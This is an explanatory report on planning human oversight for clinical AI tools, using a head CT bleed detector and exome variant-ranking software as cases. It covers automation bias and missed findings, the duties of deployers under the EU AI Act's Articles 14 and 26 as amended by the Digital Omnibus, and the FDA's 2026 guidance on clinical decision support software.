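# Human oversight plans for diagnostic and variant interpretation AI in clinical use

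## What oversight of a clinical AI tool means and who takes part

Hospitals and laboratories use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with diagnosis in two main ways. A decision-support tool gives a clinician an alert, a finding or a recommendation about a patient. A variant interpretation tool ranks the variants in a patient's DNA or helps classify them as disease-causing, harmless or uncertain. Both make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the output and can reject it. Human oversight means this checking, plus monitoring how a tool performs over many patients and restricting it or switching it off if it performs badly. An oversight plan is the document that assigns this work for one tool in one setting. It specifies who checks the output, at which steps they can intervene, where they report problems, and what they record.

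### One scan and one exome

Suppose a man of seventy falls at home and the emergency department sends him for a head CT scan to check for bleeding inside the skull, which is life-threatening and may require surgery. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department that installed an AI bleed detector in 2018. Every relevant scan went to the software automatically, and a suspected bleed triggered a notification at the radiologist's workstation. Radiologists there began reading scans by urgency instead of in order of arrival. The appeal of such a tool is faster detection, and *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

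The tool's output can be very simple. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, studied a detector at a Danish hospital that sent suspicious slices back to the image archive with the label "suspected hemorrhage" and sent nothing for a negative result. Either way, the radiologist reads the scan, decides whether there is a bleed, signs a report and telephones if the finding is urgent. The doctors treat the patient based on that report.

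A doctor may order an exome, a test that reads the protein-coding parts of the genome, for a child with seizures and delayed development that earlier tests have not explained. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical exome sequencing*, Pan, Danley and colleagues (2026) describe how their Pittsburgh laboratory, which tested 822 children between 2021 and 2024, handled such samples. A genetic counsellor reads the clinical records and enters the child's features as standard terms, such as "Hypotonia" or "Absent speech". The software compares the variants with those terms and sorts them into a "most likely" group, ranked 1 to 10 in its newer version, and a "candidate" group that can run to about rank 200. A genomic analyst reviews the flagged variants by hand and classifies them under professional guidelines. The counsellor and the laboratory director review the selected variants again before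 the report becomes final. An authorised laboratory professional approves the report for release, a step called sign-out.

A high rank does not establish that a variant causes the patient's illness. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* notes that a variant can damage a gene unrelated to the illness, so ranking has to combine the variant's likely harm with its fit to the patient's symptoms. Even after expert review, the answer is often unclear. In Pittsburgh, 181 of the 822 children received a definite diagnosis, while 325 had an uncertain result, usually a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), which is a genetic change with too little evidence to call it disease-causing or harmless.

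Law and hospital policy repeatedly use certain terms for the people and organisations in these two stories. The provider develops the tool and places it on the market. The providers here are iSchemaView, for the Danish bleed detector, and Illumina, for the Pittsburgh ranking software. The deployer is the hospital or laboratory that uses the tool. The operator is the person who works with the output on a given case, here the radiologist or the genomic analyst. An intervention point is any step at which someone can accept, change, ignore or stop an output. For the scan, the obvious intervention point is the radiologist's reading before she signs.

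An override is a recorded decision that differs from the tool's output. For example, a radiologist records that a suspected bleed marked by the software is a harmless calcification, or an analyst adds a variant that the software left out. Without a record, the report is still correct, but no one can count the override later. Escalation means passing a case or a fault to someone with more expertise or authority, by a set route and within a set time. The radiologist might ask a neuroradiologist for a second opinion, or the analyst might take a doubtful variant to the director.

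Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine flags, or doesn't flag, without enough checking. In the Pittsburgh data, 38 of the 152 disease-causing variants reported in children with a diagnosis were outside the "most likely" group, so an analyst who trusted the sorting and reviewed only that group would have missed a quarter of them.

### The task and the people who watch over it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It separates the task from its oversight. For a head CT, the task includes finding the bleed, the software, the radiologist, and the protocols and computer systems around them. Oversight means deliberately monitoring all of this and intervening to reduce harm. On this view, monitoring only the software's accuracy is too narrow, because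 a decent detector is still a hazard when used by an exhausted radiologist who has ninety seconds per scan.

Gaube and colleagues treat performing a task and overseeing the AI tool as roles that one person may combine. A radiologist performs the task when she reads the scan, and she oversees the tool when she rejects a false mark and reports that it keeps coming up. Combining the roles makes staffing easier, but she then has to fit both into the same working time.

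The framework divides oversight by what the overseer watches. Case-level oversight, which Gaube and colleagues call "real-time", means checking the output for one patient, and overruling it where necessary, before it affects care. "Case-level" suits genetics better than "real-time" because an exome can take 20 to 40 hours of expert time. The reporting radiologist and the genomic analyst work at this level.

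System-level oversight ("systemic" in the paper) means monitoring the tool over many cases and having the power to restrict, change or suspend it. In the worked example for head CT, senior radiologists and safety staff meet weekly or monthly, or after an incident, to review alert rates, clusters of overrides and unusual processing times. They can limit the tool to certain patients, suspend it, or require the provider to update it.

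Compliance oversight means checking whether the tool's use still complies with the law, the device's approval and the contract. Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators do this checking, and they can order corrections or withdraw certification.

The levels depend on each other. A radiologist who sees the same false mark in five patients can correct their reports, but she cannot retrain the software. The senior staff who could have it retrained will not know about the pattern unless she tells them. They may also see good monthly averages even when the tool works badly for one group of patients.

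Gaube and colleagues applied the scheme to four fields, including diagnostic radiology, and report that filling in their template exposed gaps in responsibility. This is evidence that the scheme can be applied, but nobody has yet compared hospitals that follow it with hospitals that do not.

### What an overseer needs

Human oversight of a machine achieves little unless the overseer can find errors and act on them. Gaube and colleagues describe the preconditions for monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, the overseer must have the relevant information in time, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. For example, a rule that lets a radiologist request a second opinion is of little use during a night shift if nobody is available to give one.

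These preconditions build on an earlier analysis, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. In it, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only if she has real influence over the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions, and intends to do the job properly. Monotonous work can weaken her control over her own actions, because a normal person's attention drifts. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default disregards what the overseer does.

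A reviewer can be present, expert and fully authorised and still fail on the first of these preconditions. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in an American network that reads scans remotely. Seven of them volunteered that the bleed detector's output was sometimes late or missing when they dictated the report. If a radiologist reads such a scan competently and signs the report, and the software's result arrives ten minutes later, the file will hold both an AI output and a specialist's signature. An auditor would conclude that she had checked the output, although she never saw it. The patient has still had an ordinary expert reading and may not be harmed. But if the late result marked a bleed that she had overlooked, someone in the department needs to receive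 it, and a plan that counts signatures will not reveal that nobody does.

In the same survey, about a third of respondents (21 of 65) said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, which suggests that formal authority can be weaker in practice. These are opinions from one network about one product, and they do not show that anyone held back from an override. Still, they are a reason to ask whether staff believe they have the authority that the policy gives them.

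Motivation is harder to write into a policy. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for a clear account of their role and some insight into the system's weaknesses. An analyst with a long list of ranked variants is in a somewhat similar position, although marking exams is very different from medicine.

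When these conditions aren't met, having an overseer can be worse than having none, because everyone else becomes less careful. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

### False alarms and misses

An overseer has to catch both false alarms, where the tool marks disease that is not there, and misses, where it does not mark disease that is. Antulov and colleagues counted both in 844 consecutive emergency head scans, using the agreed reading of two senior neuroradiologists as the right answer. The tool marked 55 of the 63 scans with a bleed and missed 8. It also marked 203 scans without a bleed, so nearly four out of five marks were wrong. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans missed 3 bleeds and raised 72 false alarms. The scans date from 2021 and the software was version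 1.0. Its maker has since obtained clearance for a version with much better reported accuracy, so these results illustrate the problem but should not be used to judge current products.

False alarms take up radiologists' time and try their patience. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds for scans with a false alarm. In the teleradiology survey, 20 of 65 radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. But a radiologist can check a false alarm by looking at the slice the software marked, where she sees thickened membrane or calcium instead of blood.

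When the tool misses a finding, the radiologist sees nothing on the screen, but an empty screen can have other causes. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, the software ran successfully on 432 of 435 scans and produced no analysis for the other three. Unless the system displays "analysis complete, nothing found", a radiologist cannot tell a clean scan from a missed bleed or a failed analysis. The only dependable way to catch a miss is to read the whole scan as if the tool did not exist, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. Four of the 65 teleradiologists admitted to looking less thoroughly after a negative result, and the true figure may well be higher because people tend to under-report this.

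A miss can also do more damage than the same oversight would have done before the tool arrived, because of the reading order. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, all at the US Food and Drug Administration when they did the work, modelled the radiologist's list as a queue in which flagged scans go ahead of all the others. If $Se$ is the tool's sensitivity (the share of diseased scans it flags), the average wait for a diseased patient is

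$$W_D = W_+ \times Se + W_- \times (1 - Se)$$

where $W_+$ is the wait for flagged scans and $W_-$ the wait for unflagged ones. The missed patients are in the last term, and the average conceals them.

Take the paper's example of a single radiologist who needs ten minutes per scan and has work for 80 per cent of her time. One scan in ten shows disease, and the tool flags 95 per cent of those and 11 per cent of the rest. The standard formulas for such a queue give an average wait of 40 minutes without the tool. With it, a flagged scan waits about 2 minutes and an unflagged one about 49. Diseased patients as a group gain a great deal, while the one whom the tool missed waits nine minutes longer than if the hospital had never bought it. (The paper's text puts the average saving here at about an hour, which is more than the 40 minutes there were to save, so the direction deserves more trust than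 the exact minutes.)

*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examines a workflow in which no ophthalmologist reviews the images that the AI calls negative, so no later human reading can catch disease that the AI missed.

Studies of these tools can also fail to count misses. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* compared positive AI results with the final radiology reports, but nobody re-evaluated the 2,018 negative scans, so the study could count false alarms but not misses. The exome figures have a less obvious form of this weakness, because the total of 152 disease-causing variants would exclude any that both the Pittsburgh software and the staff overlooked. The software flagged 150 of the 152. A quality filter had removed the other two because near-identical stretches of DNA elsewhere in the genome weakened their signal. Staff found them only because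 each child's symptoms pointed strongly to one gene, which led someone to turn off the filters and search that gene by hand.

### Five questions for any arrangement

All of this comes down to five questions, and they are the ones to put to each of the laws and deployments discussed below.

1. Who checks? The answer should be a role that someone actually fills on a given shift, such as the reporting radiologist. "The department" will not do.
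2. At which point in the work? A check before the report goes out can protect this patient. An audit a month later can protect only the next ones.
3. With what power? The overseer may be free to ignore one output, or to suspend the tool for the whole hospital, or she may only be able to complain.
4. Whom do they alert? A radiologist who finds a repeated fault needs a named recipient, and so does a result that arrives after she has signed.
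5. What record shows that the checking happened and worked? A signature is evidence that someone approved a report. Evidence that the person would have caught a wrong output has to come from elsewhere: from logged overrides, from re-reading a sample of the scans that the tool left unmarked, or from seeded cases, which are test cases with a known answer that measure whether overseers catch an error.

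## What European law requires of hospitals and laboratories

In the European Union, two sets of rules affect who checks a clinical AI tool. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), govern whether a manufacturer may sell the tool. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for the provider and the deployer. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes a CT bleed detector and most variant software sold for diagnosis. The duties for high-risk tools start on 2 August 2028. Article 14 sets out what the tool must allow its overseers to do, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do.

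This report uses "operator" for the radiologist or analyst, but the AI Act uses it for any business or institution in the chain from provider to deployer. The Act refers to the radiologist or analyst as a "natural person" who has the task of oversight. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions with the latest changes marked.

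### Article 14: what the tool must allow

The first of the five paragraphs in *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design and build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, during both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is surely foreseeable that a tired radiologist will treat an unmarked scan as cleared, so the provider of a bleed detector has to allow for that mistake.

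The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the tool's risk, autonomy and context. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a bleed detector, a built-in measure could be a message that distinguishes "nothing found" from "not analysed", and a deployer measure could be a full reading of every unmarked scan. The provider must identify all of these measures before the tool goes on sale, so a hospital can ask for the list before it signs the contract.

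The fourth paragraph names five abilities that the tool, as delivered, must give its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the CT tool they come to this:

- (a) Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly. The radiologist needs to know that it mistakes calcium for blood, and she needs to see which scans it failed to process.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The provider can put a warning in the manual and the training, though whether awareness prevents the bias is a question for experiments.
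- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A "suspected hemorrhage" label is not a diagnosis, and a missing label is not a negative report.
- (d) Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The reporting software must accept a report that contradicts the mark.
- (e) Interrupt the tool with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. If the detector has been reordering the reading list, switching it off is only half the job, because unflagged scans may already have dropped to the bottom. A safe state would put the list back in its old order and have someone look at what is waiting.

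The fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance. The Act does not require a second reader for a scan or a variant.

All five abilities concern what the tool makes possible. A provider could comply with the paragraph by supplying a clear manual, a good screen and a working off switch, without anyone finding out whether the radiologists in a particular hospital catch wrong outputs.

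### Article 26: what the hospital must do

EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* gives the consolidated wording of Article 26 as of 27 July 2026. The duties in the article could almost serve as the headings of an oversight plan. Each is a line in the table, worked out for an imaginary hospital's bleed detector. Only the six months for logs is a legal limit, and the other numbers and intervals are examples.

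| Duty in Article 26 | Line in the plan for the CT tool |
|---|---|
| Use the tool according to its instructions (paragraph 1) | The radiographer sends only adult head scans without contrast dye to the software. Radiologists read all other scans without it. |
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support (paragraph 2) | The reporting radiologist on each shift checks every output. The head of neuroradiology or the on-call deputy can suspend the tool. All have completed the training, and the rota leaves time to read unmarked scans in full. |
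| Ensure relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls them (paragraph 4) | The lead radiographer compares slice thickness and scanner settings with the instructions every month and after each scanner change. |
| Monitor the tool's operation (paragraph 5) | Each month the head of neuroradiology reviews failed analyses, false alarms and a re-read sample of 100 unmarked scans. |
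| Suspend the tool and report if it may present a risk (paragraph 5) | The person who holds the power to suspend switches it off the same day. The patient safety office informs the provider and the authority. |
| Report a serious incident (paragraph 5) | The patient safety office telephones the provider at once, then informs the importer or distributor and the authority. |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months (paragraph 6) | The IT department exports the logs monthly and keeps them as long as the images. |
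| Inform affected staff and their representatives before use (paragraph 7) | The department head tells the radiologists and the staff council what the software records about their work. |

For the second duty, the binding text requires an overseer to have competence, training, the authority to act and the necessary support. The plain-language summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 26* mentions only "competent human oversight". A hospital that relied on the summary could appoint an excellent radiologist who lacks the time for the job and the authority to switch a system off.

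Beyond that, the hospital is free to organise its own staff. The Act sets no staffing ratio, no fixed interval between audits and no point in the work at which the check has to happen, though the provider's instructions may specify that point. Of the five questions any oversight arrangement has to answer, the law deals fairly well with who checks, with what power and whom they alert. It mostly leaves the timing to the provider's instructions and the hospital.

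The hospital's duty over input data extends only to what the hospital controls. It covers the scan settings and the selection of images sent to the software, because radiology staff choose both. It doesn't cover the scans the provider used to train the software, since the staff had no say in those.

The strongest of these duties is to suspend use. When a deployer has "reason to consider" that a tool may endanger people even though staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. It is hard to know when to suspend, because every detector misses some bleeds and Article 26 gives no threshold. Suppose the instructions state that the tool finds 95 per cent of bleeds and the hospital's own re-reading suggests 87 per cent. One month's sample might be too small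 to prove anything, but "reason to consider" requires less than proof. A hospital that sets its threshold in advance won't have to argue about it with the provider when a problem arises.

A serious incident includes a malfunction or incident that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death or serious harm to someone's health. This could well include the death of a patient because an unmarked scan sat at the bottom of the list. The deployer must immediately tell the provider first, and then the others.

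Article 73 sets out the provider's own duty to report, generally within 15 days, or within 10 after a death. For medical devices, it limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has a system for reporting harm to health. Article 26 has no matching exception for the deployer, so the cautious reading is that a hospital should report harm through both channels. A single form sent to both would be enough.

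Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If a detector runs on the provider's servers, the hospital may be unable to see most of the record unless its contract gives it access. An automatic log may also show when the tool marked a scan but not that the radiologist rejected the mark, so a hospital that wants to count overrides may have to record them itself. Six months is also short, because a missed finding can come to light years later. Even when logs are kept, someone has to analyse them to produce evidence that checking worked.

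### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. Standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), medical devices and in vitro diagnostics stay under the Act's high-risk rules, but those rules now apply to them from 2 August 2028. For the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, the rules apply from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 or 73 of the Act.

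The high-risk rules apply to a detector put on the market before August 2028 only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private clinic could therefore run an old detector outside Article 26 for years, while a public hospital with the same product might face the 2030 deadline. The hospital's position is unclear because the Act does not define "public authority" and elsewhere uses the phrase "bodies governed by public law". A radiology department with one old tool and one new one would be unwise to oversee them to different standards.

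The Omnibus also softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under Article 26, the people who oversee a high-risk tool must still have the necessary competence and training. A short lecture might satisfy Article 4 for the whole department, but it is unlikely to meet the Article 26 requirement for the radiologist who checks the detector's output.

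### Which tools are high-risk

Medical AI becomes high-risk by one of two routes. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes the first. The tool must be a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law must require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The same test applies to in vitro diagnostics.

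The test depends on the device's risk class. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at present in class IIa or higher under the MDR. Those classes need a notified body, so a bleed detector meets both conditions. Under the IVDR, human genetic tests are class C, which also needs a notified body, so a variant interpretation tool sold for diagnosis will normally be high-risk too.

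The second route is Annex III, which lists uses that make a system high-risk whether or not a notified body reviews it. One listed use is emergency healthcare patient triage. This clearly covers an algorithm that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency, even if the hospital wrote it.

A detector that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list is harder to classify. It ranks images, but their order determines which emergency patients wait. The classification affects the hospital's duties as well as the date they start. If the tool falls under Annex III, the hospital must also tell patients about it when it helps to make decisions about them. A public hospital, or a private one that provides public services, must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first use and describe the human oversight in that assessment. A hospital in doubt should ask the provider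 in writing how it has classified the tool.

Some software falls outside the Act because the legal definition of AI requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A program that removes every variant found in more than one per cent of the population does not meet this definition, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote. Calling software "rule-based" does not guarantee that it is exempt, though, since the Omnibus lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI that notified bodies may assess.

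MDCG 2025-6, guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group of national regulators, explains how the AI Act and device law apply together. It covers device software that meets the Act's definition of AI, so it does not apply to the fixed filter. It treats devices that a health institution makes and uses in-house as outside the notified-body route, because no notified body assesses them. The guidance isn't binding and predates the Omnibus, but the Omnibus did not remove the condition this interpretation depends on.

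### A purchased and an in-house variant pipeline

For example, two laboratories might each test children with unexplained seizures. The first buys variant-ranking software with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The software learned from data how to rank variants, so it is AI, and because it is a class C diagnostic, a notified body must assess it. Buying such software from August 2028 onward makes the laboratory the deployer of a high-risk system, with every duty in the table above.

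The input-data duty matters more in variant interpretation than in radiology, because the laboratory's own genetic counsellor enters the phenotype terms that the software uses to rank genes. If she leaves out "Hypotonia", the right gene may rank lower even when the software works correctly. The plan should name someone to check the terms before the ranking runs, and again if the result makes no clinical sense.

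The first laboratory can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on the tool or makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Choosing a cut-off that the instructions permit does not count, but retraining the ranking on the laboratory's own past cases may well count. The laboratory would then take over the provider's obligations, including the design rules in Article 14, and the original provider would have to share its documentation and the known failure modes.

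The second laboratory writes its own pipeline. At first the pipeline uses fixed filters for population frequency and a list of known epilepsy genes, so it falls outside the AI Act. A year later the laboratory's bioinformatician adds a trained model to rank the variants that pass the filters, which makes the pipeline an AI system. The laboratory is now both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider covers those who develop a system and put it into service for their own use. But no notified body assesses the pipeline, so under MDCG 2025-6 it isn't high-risk, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies.

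The IVDR's in-house exemption applies only if the laboratory does not supply the pipeline to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. The laboratory must also work under a quality management system, comply with ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules, document how it made the software, review experience from clinical use and correct faults. From the end of 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. If the laboratory supplies a copy to a hospital under separate ownership, it loses the exemption. It then becomes a manufacturer, needs a notified body and takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system.

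Software that an outside body has examined therefore brings more oversight duties than in-house software that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. The in-house conditions narrow the gap, since reviewing clinical experience is a form of system-level oversight, but they don't cover automation bias or the power to stop the tool. A missed variant does the same harm to the child in either case, so a laboratory using in-house software would do well to write its oversight plan as if Article 26 applied.

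### What binds today

Until the high-risk rules start, the legal requirements for oversight come mainly from other laws. Device law requires the manufacturer of a CE-marked tool to monitor its performance after sale and report serious incidents. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is 10 days after a death and 2 days when there is a serious threat to public health. Hospitals have a limited role in this system. The MDR requires member states to encourage health professionals to report suspected incidents, and some countries go further. German law, for example, requires professional users of a device to report them.

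Data protection law may require an impact assessment before a hospital enters patient records into a new tool. Article 4 of the AI Act, which covers staff knowledge of AI, already applies. The conditions for in-house software also apply now, except the one about equivalent products.

Oversight of individual cases already has a firm legal basis, mainly in professional duty. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it under national negligence law and her profession's rules, whatever the software marked. In an accredited laboratory, sign-out is compulsory. System-level oversight has a much weaker legal basis, because EU law does not yet oblige a hospital to monitor a purchased detector across many patients or to suspend it when its performance appears poor.

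### The objection about double regulation

Makers of medical AI object that the EU regulates them twice. Device law already requires them to manage risks, compile technical documentation, run a quality system and undergo assessment by a notified body, and the AI Act requires versions of all four. According to Legal 500, the sector put considerable pressure on legislators during the Omnibus negotiations to exclude medical devices. Oliver Várhelyi, the EU health commissioner, warns in Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate* that unpredictable device certification procedures and rising costs can delay new products and endanger the supply of existing ones.

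The legislators kept devices in the AI Act and tried to remove its overlap with device law. One notified body can check both sets of requirements in a single assessment. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, provided that overall protection does not fall. Guidelines on avoiding duplication are due by 1 August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the package as simplification that maintains the law's main provisions.

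The objection is reasonable for manufacturers' paperwork but weak against Article 26, because device law mostly covers making and selling products and has hardly any rules on who in a hospital checks the output. The Omnibus makes the same distinction. It lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 (including Article 14) and 17 to 25 for devices, but not Article 26.

A separate reform could still change this. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* notes that on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising both device regulations. Várhelyi describes the proposal as bringing all the rules on AI into device law. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns of a "sector exit" from the AI Act through this reform. The association represents testing companies, which earn money from assessments, but the treatment of machinery in the Omnibus suggests that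 its concern is reasonable.

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's Articles apply. The Commission must write the Act's design requirements, including those of Article 14, into machinery law, but its instruction to do so does not mention Article 26. If medical devices were treated the same way, a bleed detector would still need an off switch, but the hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint someone with the authority to use it could disappear.

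The Commission's proposed revision would also move software that guides care in non-serious situations down to class I, where the manufacturer declares conformity without a notified body. Because it would no longer need a notified body, such software would also leave the high-risk category. A bleed detector, used in a life-threatening emergency, would stay in a higher class. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the amendments in Parliament's draft report are unlikely to widen class I much.

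Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices and asks the Commission for rules adapted to them. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could preserve duties similar to those in Article 26, whichever law contains them. The full Parliament was due to vote at its 14 to 17 December session, before negotiations with the Council. Unless those negotiations produce a different rule, hospitals should plan for 2 August 2028.

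## What rules in the United States and England require

From 2028, European law will require hospitals to give named people authority to oversee a high-risk tool. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Its main rule on decision-support software determines which products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices and puts no duty on hospitals. In England, a standard for health organisations already calls for a named clinician and a written analysis of what could go wrong.

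### The four American criteria

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which software is excluded. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the corrected text. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows manufacturers how the FDA intends to apply the statute.

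Software for health professionals stays outside device law only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
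4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she decides about a patient.

A CT bleed detector fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. Variant interpretation tools generally fail it too, because the FDA counts genetic sequences as "patterns". These include variant call format (VCF) files, which list where a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Software that searches this data for variants, or judges their clinical relevance, therefore performs a device function.

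A program that starts from a finished test result can qualify for the exemption. In one of the FDA's examples, a doctor enters the mutation result from an authorised lung cancer test and the program lists the approved treatments for that mutation. A program that reads the patient's VCF file and recommends treatments cannot qualify, even if the doctor sees much the same list of drugs.

### When a clinician can review the basis

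The fourth criterion matters most for software that reads ordinary medical records. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the intended users and patients, identifying the data the software needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or corrupted data.

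One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and indicates what is missing from the record. A doctor with enough time could work through the same steps and disagree with the suggestion.

In another FDA example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent and the users are competent, but the software doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the variables that drove the recommendation, and the developer leaves out details about the validation data. The FDA concludes that a clinician can't independently review the basis for the recommendation, so the software is a device.

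The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because even a full explanation is of little use to someone who has no time to read it. A sepsis alert is therefore a device, even if it uses only information from the patient's record. So is a program that takes a radiologist's written findings on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug.

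The FDA bases this position on automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure. The FDA distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed on an unmarked scan could be making the second error.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by Cooley, a law firm that advises software companies, calls this reasoning controversial. Doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is weak support for a medical rule, but the concern could still be valid.

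### What changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer several options to meet the third criterion, which was awkward when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, though the software still lacks the statutory exemption.

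Cooley describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", which is looser than the FDA's wording. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) states more exactly that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute but relaxed enforcement. Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

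This could affect checking in practice, because a list requires the doctor to choose, whereas she can accept a single recommendation with one click. But the old position was a poor substitute for checking, since a list padded with unsuitable alternatives would not make her decisions safer.

The FDA also moved its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington expects little practical change, because the agency still regards software for such decisions as a device. The guidance does not define "time-critical", but one example gives a rough indication. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

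The rules for newer tools may change again. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them and monitor them after sale.

### Why a reviewable design does not produce a review

If a hospital installs the kidney software from the FDA's example, each recommendation comes with its guideline and the patient's data, but a doctor could accept forty of them without opening any of the explanations. The software would still meet the fourth criterion, because that criterion concerns what the developer designed the software to enable. The hospital would not break any rule in the FDA guidance either, because the guidance does not require it to provide time for review or to record whether review took place.

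Regulating software as a medical device brings more scrutiny of the product, but it doesn't fill this gap. The manufacturer of a bleed detector needs FDA authorisation and has continuing duties after sale. The FDA doesn't check whether the hospital's night rota leaves enough time to read scans the software hasn't marked.

American hospitals are legally required to report some harm from devices. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must inform the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must generally report serious injuries to the manufacturer within the same period. These reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. When a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the software also missed, the case can easily look like an ordinary reading error.

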